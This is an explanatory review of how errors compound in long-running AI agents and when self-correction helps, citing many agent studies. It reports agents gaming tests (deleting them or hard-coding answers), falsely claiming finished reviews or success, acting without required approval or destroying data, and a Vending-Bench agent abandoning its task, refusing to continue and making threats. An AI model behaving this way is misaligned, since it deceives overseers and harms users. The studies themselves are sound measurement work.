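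A model might become less accurate later in a task because it copes badly with long inputs, whatever they contain, or because its own earlier mistakes lead to more. Sinha and colleagues separated the two explanations by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measuring its accuracy at turn 100. The history stayed about the same length, so any difference in accuracy between an all-correct history and a partly wrong one had to come from the errors.

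Both explanations were right. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

Model size helped when the history was correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were then almost perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from a useful skill: models learn a task from examples in the prompt by continuing the pattern. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, including a history full of wrong answers.

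That explanation also limits how far the experiment applies to real use. A history in which half the answers are wrong at random is unlike an ordinary run by a good agent, and a model might reasonably respond to it as if accuracy weren't wanted. The results at low error rates are therefore the most relevant.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, did not show this effect. At turn 100, they were as accurate with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. The cause could be their training, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. It could also be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still made more mistakes when their history contained mistakes.

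Most leading agents now run on models trained to reason, so self-conditioning in this narrow form may matter less than it did in 2025. But reasoning doesn't undo earlier damage, such as a broken file or a deleted record. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three agent tests, and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household-task test ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, the agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough, since an agent may also repeat itself because it has no better idea.

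### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

Sinha and colleagues also asked how much longer a task a model can complete if it makes slightly fewer mistakes. Like LeCun, they assumed that errors are independent and fatal. The length H at which a model with accuracy p per step succeeds with probability s is then:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 91% increases the 50% length only from 6.6 steps to 7.3. Going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 34 to 69, and reaching 99.5% doubles it again to 138. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, so task length can grow steadily while scores on short tests barely change.

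Measurements by Sinha and colleagues show the same thing for the reasoning models of 2025. They gave each model all its words in a single turn and searched for the largest number of words it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last two columns apply the formula to their results.

| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied accuracy per word | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
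| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ in accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points per word, but GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words.

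The implied accuracies are averages and assume that the models never corrected themselves.

### A wrong count that never corrects itself

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a newer, more detailed experiment with one of the same models, Qwen3-8B. With thinking switched off, the model processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it wrote the number of records so far, copied a code and added two numbers, or flagged the record if its code had appeared before.

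In 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Continuing the pattern is enough to count correctly, since each number is one more than the last. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers, at about step 100, so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps every time.

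The tendency to continue a pattern preserved the count whether it was right or wrong. The experiment shows that a mistake can persist, but not that the wrong count caused other kinds of mistakes.

When Serval inserted a block of unrelated prose before each record, the model's count went wrong in all 20 runs and seldom recovered. On one of the two machines, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had the wrong count. The added prose had much less effect on copying and adding, which the model can do from the current record alone.

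Serval's results also show why a rising error rate doesn't prove that one mistake makes the next more likely. Errors in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. But the task had also become harder, partly because there were more codes to remember, and the longest gaps between a code and its repeat could occur only late in the run. For gaps of 5 or 40 records, which occurred in both halves, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second.

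### A simulated vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a test of long runs that is closer to office work than adding numbers is. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the test. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders goods by email, sets prices, and has a second agent restock the machine and collect the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines sales from price, weather, season and day of the week.

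A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, usually about 25 million tokens, and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth (cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock). Each model had five runs. One person also played the game once, for five hours, with no prior knowledge of it.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
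|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

The best model earned more than the person on average, but it sold nothing in one run, and its net worth grew in three of its five runs. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's runs failed within a few days without a sale, but one did well enough to raise its average to a small profit. Since no run ended below $476, the successful one ended at no more than about $955.

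### How derailments unfold

Most of the failures began with the same small misunderstanding. When an agent ordered goods, it received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods were already in storage, although they might arrive later in the day. It told the second agent to restock the machine, and the command failed because there was nothing to stock. The agent could have solved the problem by checking the inventory again later.

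In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent instead treated the failed command as a fault in the system. It looked for a support team that did not exist and emailed imaginary executives. It had also misread the rules and expected the business to fail after ten days without sales, so it announced that it was closing the business. The $2 daily fee continued, as the rules required, but the agent had recorded the business as closed, so it took the fee for theft and reported it to the FBI. From then on, it answered every prompt to continue by declaring that the business no longer existed, until eventually it sent nothing at all.

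Each step in this sequence follows fairly sensibly from the one before. A fee charged to a closed business would be suspicious, for example. The agent went wrong by relying on a premise it had introduced itself and didn't check again. The scaffold probably made this worse, because it showed the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. After hundreds of refusals, those tokens would have contained little else.

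Other models failed differently after similar mistakes:

- In its worst run, o3-mini began to write out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and it kept doing so for about 1,300 messages.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent increasingly extreme legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.
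- Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that the business had failed and stopped working for hundreds of messages. It then noticed that the date on a delivery email was later than its attempt to restock, tried again and made some sales.

Gemini's recovery resembles the one in Serval's experiment, where the wrong count lasted until the model received correct information from outside its own answers. But Backlund and Petersson found that models rarely recovered.

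These cases are persuasive because the agents' messages show the chain of reasoning. But they don't measure how much the first mistake raised the chance of failure, because nobody restarted the same runs with the misunderstanding removed.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

Agents probably don't derail because their input gets too long. The scaffold supplied 30,000 tokens, well below the 100,000 to 2 million that the models could read. Agents also had notepads and databases for anything they needed to keep.

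Backlund and Petersson therefore tested whether agents stopped selling around the time their 30,000-token memory filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped an average of 51 days after that point, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, which Backlund and Petersson took as evidence that growing input could not by itself explain the decline.

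That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory filled on day 111. Excluding it raises the correlation among the other eight models to 0.81. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full memory causes derailments, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and stop selling on later dates.

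Changing the memory size directly gives better evidence. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 30,000, and its sales also declined when it had only 10,000. So longer inputs seem to hurt performance, as they did in the running-total task, but agents also derail with short ones. The delivery misunderstanding doesn't require a memory failure, because it can happen on the first order.

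### Current results

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the first version's $500 starting balance and daily fee but runs for a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version. Andon Labs' slide at the AI Engineer (2026) conference lists about 2,000 turns for the test, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent tests on the slide.

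The table combines five-run averages from the leaderboard with six-run averages from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Margin on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
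| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | |

If the margins are standard deviations, Opus 5's final balances typically varied by about 19% of their average and GPT-6 Astra's by 7%. If they are standard errors of a five-run average, the figures are about 42% and 15%.

On either reading, the margins rule out total failures among these runs. If one of Opus 5's five runs had ended with the $500 it started with, the standard error would have been at least $2,400 and the standard deviation even higher. The same check rules out such a run for every model in the leaderboard's top ten. Andon Labs also reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. But five runs are too few to rule out occasional collapses, since an agent with a 20% chance of collapsing in each run would still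 get through all five about a third of the time.

Smaller mistakes may also lower an agent's earnings. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. But *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, points out that it is hard to tell from a final result why an agent succeeded or failed.

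A questionable premise can also affect a whole year's work without a visible breakdown. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recognized the test and recalled details from the original paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a set-up and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. The report doesn't establish that the suspicion caused the low score.

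### Clean runs and failed runs

For the same average number of mistakes, fewer runs contain any mistakes if one mistake makes the next more likely. For example, two agents could each average two mistakes per 100-step task. If one makes independent mistakes at a constant rate, while the other rarely makes a first mistake but becomes much less accurate after it, the second agent will complete more runs without a mistake.

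| | Independent mistakes | Snowballing mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake per step, before the first one | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a mistake per step, after the first one | 2% | 7.6% |
| Average mistakes per run | 2 | 2 |
| Runs with no mistakes | 13% | 61% |
| Average mistakes in the other runs | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Runs with three mistakes or fewer | 86% | 74% |

Most of the snowballing agent's runs have no mistakes, and the rest have several. If the task allows no mistakes, this agent does far better than the other agent, with a pass@1 of 61% versus 13% and a pass^5 of 8% versus 0.004%. If the task allows up to three, it does worse, with a pass@1 of 74% versus 86% and a pass^5 of 22% versus 47%.

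This comparison holds the average number of mistakes fixed. If the chance of a first mistake is fixed instead, snowballing doesn't affect how many runs are flawless, because it starts only after a mistake. In that case, it affects the success rate only on tasks that an agent can still complete after a mistake, which include most real work.

For a given pass@1 on a single task, pass^k is the same whether the agent fails through one small slip or a complete collapse. But snowballing can increase the damage a failed run causes. One wrong entry may take a minute to fix, while a collapsed run may leave dozens of bad emails and orders to undo.

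For a given pass@1 over a set of tasks, pass^k depends on whether repeated runs tend to fail on the same tasks, as it did for agents A and B. An agent that collapses on every run of any task with a misleading error message, and completes all the others, resembles A. An agent that may collapse by chance on any task resembles B, so its pass^k is much lower.

The agents in the original Vending-Bench were closer to B. The delivery date was a possible source of error in every run, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in three runs and lost it in two. Serval reports a similar pattern in the ledger task, where the results of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, tended to be all-or-nothing.

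## When does self-correction help, and when does it do harm?

Self-correction means that an agent finds and repairs its own earlier mistakes during a run. In the earlier example of a 100-step task with a 2% error rate, repairing nine in ten mistakes raised the success rate from 13% to 82%. The 82% figure holds only if checking never does harm. But an agent that rechecks a working login page may make an unnecessary change that breaks it.

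### A model of repair and damage

Let e be the chance of a mistake on each step, r the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, and s the chance that checking spoils a correct step. A step ends up wrong if the agent makes a mistake and doesn't repair it, or if it gets the step right and then spoils it. The chance of finishing n steps with nothing wrong is therefore:

S = (1 − e(1 − r) − (1 − e)s)ⁿ

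The table applies this to a 100-step task and two agents, one of which makes a twentieth as many mistakes as the other.

| | 2% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 13% | 90% |
| Checking repairs nine in ten mistakes | 82% | 99% |
| The same, but one mistake in ten is irreversible | 68% | 98% |
| Checking repairs nine in ten mistakes and spoils 0.5% of correct steps | 50% | 60% |

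If checking spoils just one correct step in 200, the less accurate agent's success rate drops from 82% to 50%, which is still much higher than with no checking. The more accurate agent would do better without checking, because the same check lowers its success rate from 90% to 60%.

Checking helps only if it repairs more steps than it spoils. If e is the agent's error rate per step, r is the share of wrong steps that checking repairs, and s is the share of correct steps it spoils, then er must exceed (1 − e)s. More accurate agents therefore need checks that spoil a smaller share of correct steps. If checking repairs nine in ten mistakes, it can spoil up to 1.8% of correct steps for an agent with a 2% error rate before it does more harm than good. At a 0.1% error rate, the limit is 0.09%.

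In this simple model, every mistake has the same chance of repair, although in practice a mistake is usually harder to undo once later work depends on it.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Checking afterwards can't undo an irreversible action. If one mistake in ten is irreversible, the agent with a 2% error rate can finish at most 82% of its runs, even if it repairs every other mistake.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents' actions by how hard they are to undo. A draft for a person to read is fully reversible, while a payment or a report filed with a regulator is not. Many actions fall in between. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that restoring a file from a saved copy can erase a colleague's later work. An agent can reverse a change it made without the required approval, but *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) points out that the agent still acted without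 approval.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) collects several real cases. An agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. She thought it had lost that instruction when it summarized its history. In another case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a file path wrong in a delete command and erased the user's home directory.

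An agent's attempt to repair a fault can itself do irreversible damage. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain computer systems, agents deleted live database files and wiped a machine to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. Such actions were rare. A review of the logs from 515 attempts flagged three destructive file operations, though it was not exhaustive.

### Reviewing without new evidence

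A failed test gives a coding agent information it didn't have when it wrote the code, whereas a model that only rereads its answer gets no new information. Researchers call this rereading intrinsic self-correction, and early results were poor.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again. They compared this with a version that stopped as soon as the answer was right, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

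| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping once correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

If the model stops once its answer is correct, it can't spoil a correct answer, so s is zero. Without that protection, the models changed too many right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, with wrong options that looked somewhat relevant, and asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems seems to have pushed it towards them.

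Some of these drops are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its loss of four points in math after one review amounts to eight questions. But the direction was consistent. Huang and colleagues also explained some of the gains that others had reported. In one writing task, the review prompt contained a requirement that the original prompt had left unclear. When the original prompt stated it clearly, the first attempt scored 81.8, and review lowered the score to 75.1.

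### Training models to correct themselves

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that training could make self-correction raise accuracy instead of lowering it. They had a Gemini model make two attempts at each math problem. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%.

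Most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. Before training, the second attempt fixed a wrong answer on 4.6% of all problems and spoiled a correct one on 15.8%. After training, those figures were 5.8% and 1.4%. The net effect of the second attempt therefore improved by 15.6 percentage points, 14.4 of which came from spoiling fewer correct answers. On programming problems, where the researchers trained another Gemini model, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers.

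Simpler kinds of training didn't work well. A model trained on recorded examples of corrections got better at fixing the mistakes in those examples but not its own. DAgger addresses this problem in imitation learning by training on the learner's own mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the model learned to give its best answer first and then hardly change it. They solved this by training in two stages. They first trained the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to its original behavior. Then they trained both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

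Reasoning models, whose training also rewards correct results, make many corrections as they think. By 2026, asking a model to review its answer no longer usually made the answer worse. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven sets of problems and games. Review improved the models' pooled results on every set.

The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. In one type of logic puzzle, the model has to set each variable in a formula to true or false so that the whole formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on these puzzles from 76% to 94%, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of them.

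On expert-level multiple-choice questions, which are much harder to check, self-correction by one version of Gemini Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. The model's accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but it lost more than a quarter of the answers it originally had right.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found more mixed results with 29 open-weight models. Having models review their own answers lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. A model that is usually right can lose accuracy even if it repairs a large share of its errors. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but because 89% of its original answers were right, it repaired 122 and spoiled 159. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, spoiled 19% of its correct answers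 in school math and still gained 25.5 points, because it had few correct answers to lose. The settings varied between models, and some runs cut the model's reasoning short, so these examples are more informative than the overall count.

### Does a model overlook its own mistakes?

A model might fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by inserting the same mistake, such as a claim that 1 + 1 = 3, into either the user's message or the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues.

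The 14 models without reasoning training had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning they reached the right answer that much less often when the error was their own than when it was the user's. For example, a model that succeeded 80% of the time with the user's errors and 28% of the time with its own would have a blind spot of about that size. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors.

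Training data seems to be the main cause. Ordinary training examples rarely show a model correcting itself, while those produced by reasoning models are full of words such as "Wait" and "But". When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how often models overlook mistakes in normal use. When models made mistakes naturally and left them uncorrected, they caught only 4% to 11% of those same mistakes in a user's message. They may not have known enough to catch many of the rest.

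Reasoning models are still biased when they judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write fixes for real software issues and rate how likely each fix was to be correct. The models rated a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time when they gave the rating in a fresh conversation, 92% when they gave it in the conversation where they had written the code, and 89% when they gave it in the same response as the code. The bias mainly raised the ratings of broken code, where review matters most.

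The code's position in the conversation caused the bias; telling a model that it had written the code was not enough. More reasoning didn't consistently help. These findings don't contradict Tsui, who measured whether a model reached the right answer after an error, while Khullar and colleagues measured whether it gave bad work a low rating. A model could be good at reconsidering a line of thought and still be too lenient with finished code. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing work in a separate session, which takes little extra effort.

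### Evidence from outside the model

Tests and error messages give an agent feedback that doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. A failing login test, for example, may show where the mistake is, and a passing one gives the agent a reason to stop editing, which lowers the risk of breaking a correct fix.

Agents still have to act on evidence of an error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. Visible signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one sign, while recovery was still possible, in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. This comparison can't show how much responding helps, because the signs may be easier to interpret on easier tasks.

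Sometimes an agent gets no sign of a mistake when it makes one. In one run, GPT-5 had to move into a code repository before building a website. The command to move there failed without an error message, and the agent continued as if it had worked, building the whole site in the wrong place. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the finished work to the repository. In the typical failed run, the decisive mistake came at step 7 and the first visible sign of it at about step 16.

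A second model can look for mistakes that produce no error message, but it also needs something to check against. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether the agent could still recover. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the doomed runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It almost never raised the alarm in time to prevent the failure.

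### How correction loops fail

Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents did in failed runs after the point of no recovery. They identified this point in hindsight as the one after which the agent never recovered, though it might still have been able to. Wasted steps are the steps agents took after this point.

| Main behavior | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
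|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Agents seldom repeat exactly the same action after an error. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test on business software, they did so in only 12% of the runs in which they tried to recover. More often, they keep trying variations on one failed approach. Outside help can break such loops. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that sends corrective advice to coding agents in trouble. Of the runs that recovered after advice, 39% had been stuck in a loop. When advice failed, it was most often because the agent ignored it.

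**Patching symptoms.** In another Terminal-Bench run, the agent had to create a shared folder with particular access rights. Its command failed because sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, wasn't installed. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission, so it created the folder in its own home directory and checked the access rights there. They were correct, but the folder was in the wrong place. The check didn't catch this because it relied on the same false assumption as the repair.

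An agent that can't fix a login bug could weaken the test instead, by deleting it or changing the expected result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists such tampering among the ways coding agents get credit for work they haven't done. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem by comparing agents' pass rates on tests they can see and tests held back from them. The gap widened as tasks became more complex. Some of it came from deliberate gaming, such as storing the answers to the visible tests in a table. In other cases, agents built features that passed their individual tests but didn't work together. When an agent runs in a loop until the tests pass, these behaviors make its repair rate look higher than it is.

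**Declaring success early.** *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on reviewing sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap most often, but only in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

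An agent can also falsely claim success because it trusted a partial check. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), one agent raised a program's limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100 results at a time. An agent that reports success has usually stopped looking for mistakes, so the user has to find any that remain.

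### How often agents recover

Success rates alone can't show whether the hazard in METR's data falls because agents repair their mistakes. Studies that follow individual errors through a run measure recovery directly. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models identified the errors, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as repaired only if the record showed that the obstacle was gone.

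Agents repaired 55% of their errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. The web figure comes from a different model and scaffold, and the web records had no screenshots to confirm a repair, so the difference may not be due to the tasks. The table breaks down the desktop results. Its first and last columns are calculated from the study's counts.

| | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
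|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 61% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many errors unrepaired as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it made about half as many errors and repaired a larger share of them. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer errors unrepaired, because it made fewer. Repair rate alone is therefore a poor way to compare agents.

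Other studies give similar figures. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), agents that controlled robots recovered from 58% of failed actions by the end of the attempt. Lifting the empty gripper after a missed grasp didn't count as recovery. Two web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recovered from 31% and 36% of their departures from the path a person had taken. This definition of an error is looser, since a different path isn't always wrong.

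These rates are well below the nine in ten in the opening example. If an agent with a 2% error rate repaired between a third and two-thirds of its mistakes, and its corrections did no damage, it would finish 26% to 51% of its 100-step runs. The estimate is rough, because researchers tend to miss small slips that an agent fixes at once.

Repairing only some errors seems to help little. In the study by Duan and colleagues, agents completed 60% of the runs in which they repaired every error, 21% of those in which they repaired none, and 18% of those in which they repaired only some. The model predicts this pattern if one unrepaired error usually makes a run fail. However, the partly repaired runs had at least two errors each, so their tasks may have been harder.

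Agents may also learn from a repair. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of later errors of other types. Some of this difference is probably because certain types of error are consistently easy to repair.

On Terminal-Bench, 71% of successful runs included at least one error that the agent recovered from. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents succeeded more often when they read the relevant code before editing and spent more effort checking their work.

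### More successes, but less predictable costs

Self-correction can make an agent succeed more consistently but make the length of its runs less predictable, because the number and length of repairs vary. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps in a 100-step task. If it never repairs its mistakes, it always takes 100 steps and succeeds 13% of the time. If it repairs every mistake without making new ones, it always succeeds. But if nine repairs in ten take 2 steps and the tenth takes 40, its runs take 112 steps on average. The standard deviation is 18 steps, because about one run in six includes at least one long repair.

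The long tail in this example is realistic. The median repair on desktop tasks took 2 steps, but the longest took 78. Cost can rise faster than the number of steps, because the software resends the growing history to the model at every step.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software issues. On average, the most expensive run of an issue used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), the ratio between the most expensive and cheapest of ten runs was typically about 2.5. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that costs typically vary by a factor of 1.34 either side of the average, and that the spread in dollars grows almost in proportion to the average cost. These results agree well, because if costs follow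 a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.34 implies a ratio of about 1.8 for four runs and 2.5 for ten.

Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on a given issue rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which suggests unproductive repair loops. The loops may not have caused the failures, though, since a run that starts badly also needs more repairs.

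Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting the length of repairs, because successful repairs took a median of 5 steps and unsuccessful ones 12. A limit would make costs more predictable, but it would also turn some slow successes into failures, including any run that needed a 78-step repair.

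## Do more capable agents give more variable results?

Rabanser and colleagues, Khanal and colleagues, and Hägele and colleagues all report some kind of variability that rises with capability. This is surprising because stronger agents tend to make fewer mistakes and repair more of them, which should make their results vary less from run to run. The success rate alone explains much of what the three groups found.

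### One task, six models

Suppose six models, each better than the last, attempt the same login bug many times.

| Success rate | Run-to-run variance | Chance that two runs disagree | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 38% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 38% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.96 |

If a model completes a task with probability p, the variance of its results across runs is p(1 − p), which rises until the model succeeds half the time and then falls. Comparing models with 5% and 50% success rates would therefore suggest that more capable models are more variable, while comparing models with 50% and 95% success rates would suggest the opposite. The 5% and 95% models have the same variance, because the first fails as often as the second succeeds.

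Over a set of tasks with an average success rate of p, the total variance is p(1 − p), and differences between runs of the same task may account for all, some or none of it. A better model changes the total by raising the average, and it may also change the share that comes from differences between runs. Only a change in that share would show that capability makes agents erratic in a way that the success rate doesn't already explain.

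### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 research questions and each of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Success rates rose steadily over the period, but the overall reliability score increased only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. The gains may have differed because τ-bench gives agents a fixed set of tools and a simulated database, while GAIA has them use the open web, where there are more ways to fail.

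The newest models in the study continue the pattern. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were all noticeably more accurate, but according to Princeton's dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

Some parts of reliability did improve. Newer models' confidence estimates are closer to their real success rates, especially for Claude models, although most agents are still badly overconfident on τ-bench. The newest models also break far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

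The overall score is a poor guide to how much changed because one part of it can understate gains in reliability and another can overstate them. A third of the score is robustness, which had little room to rise because most models already scored close to 1 on two of the three robustness metrics. Another third is the Brier score for stated confidence, which depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it would look more reliable simply by succeeding more often. The top agent on the dashboard has an overall score of 0.87 and the bottom one 0.69, and about three-quarters of that gap comes from the Brier score. An outside review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for reviewing preprints, raised the related concern that correlated metrics might count the same property twice.

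### Are smaller models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often did not, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. They still report this in the final version of the study, which uses the corrected formula for outcome consistency.

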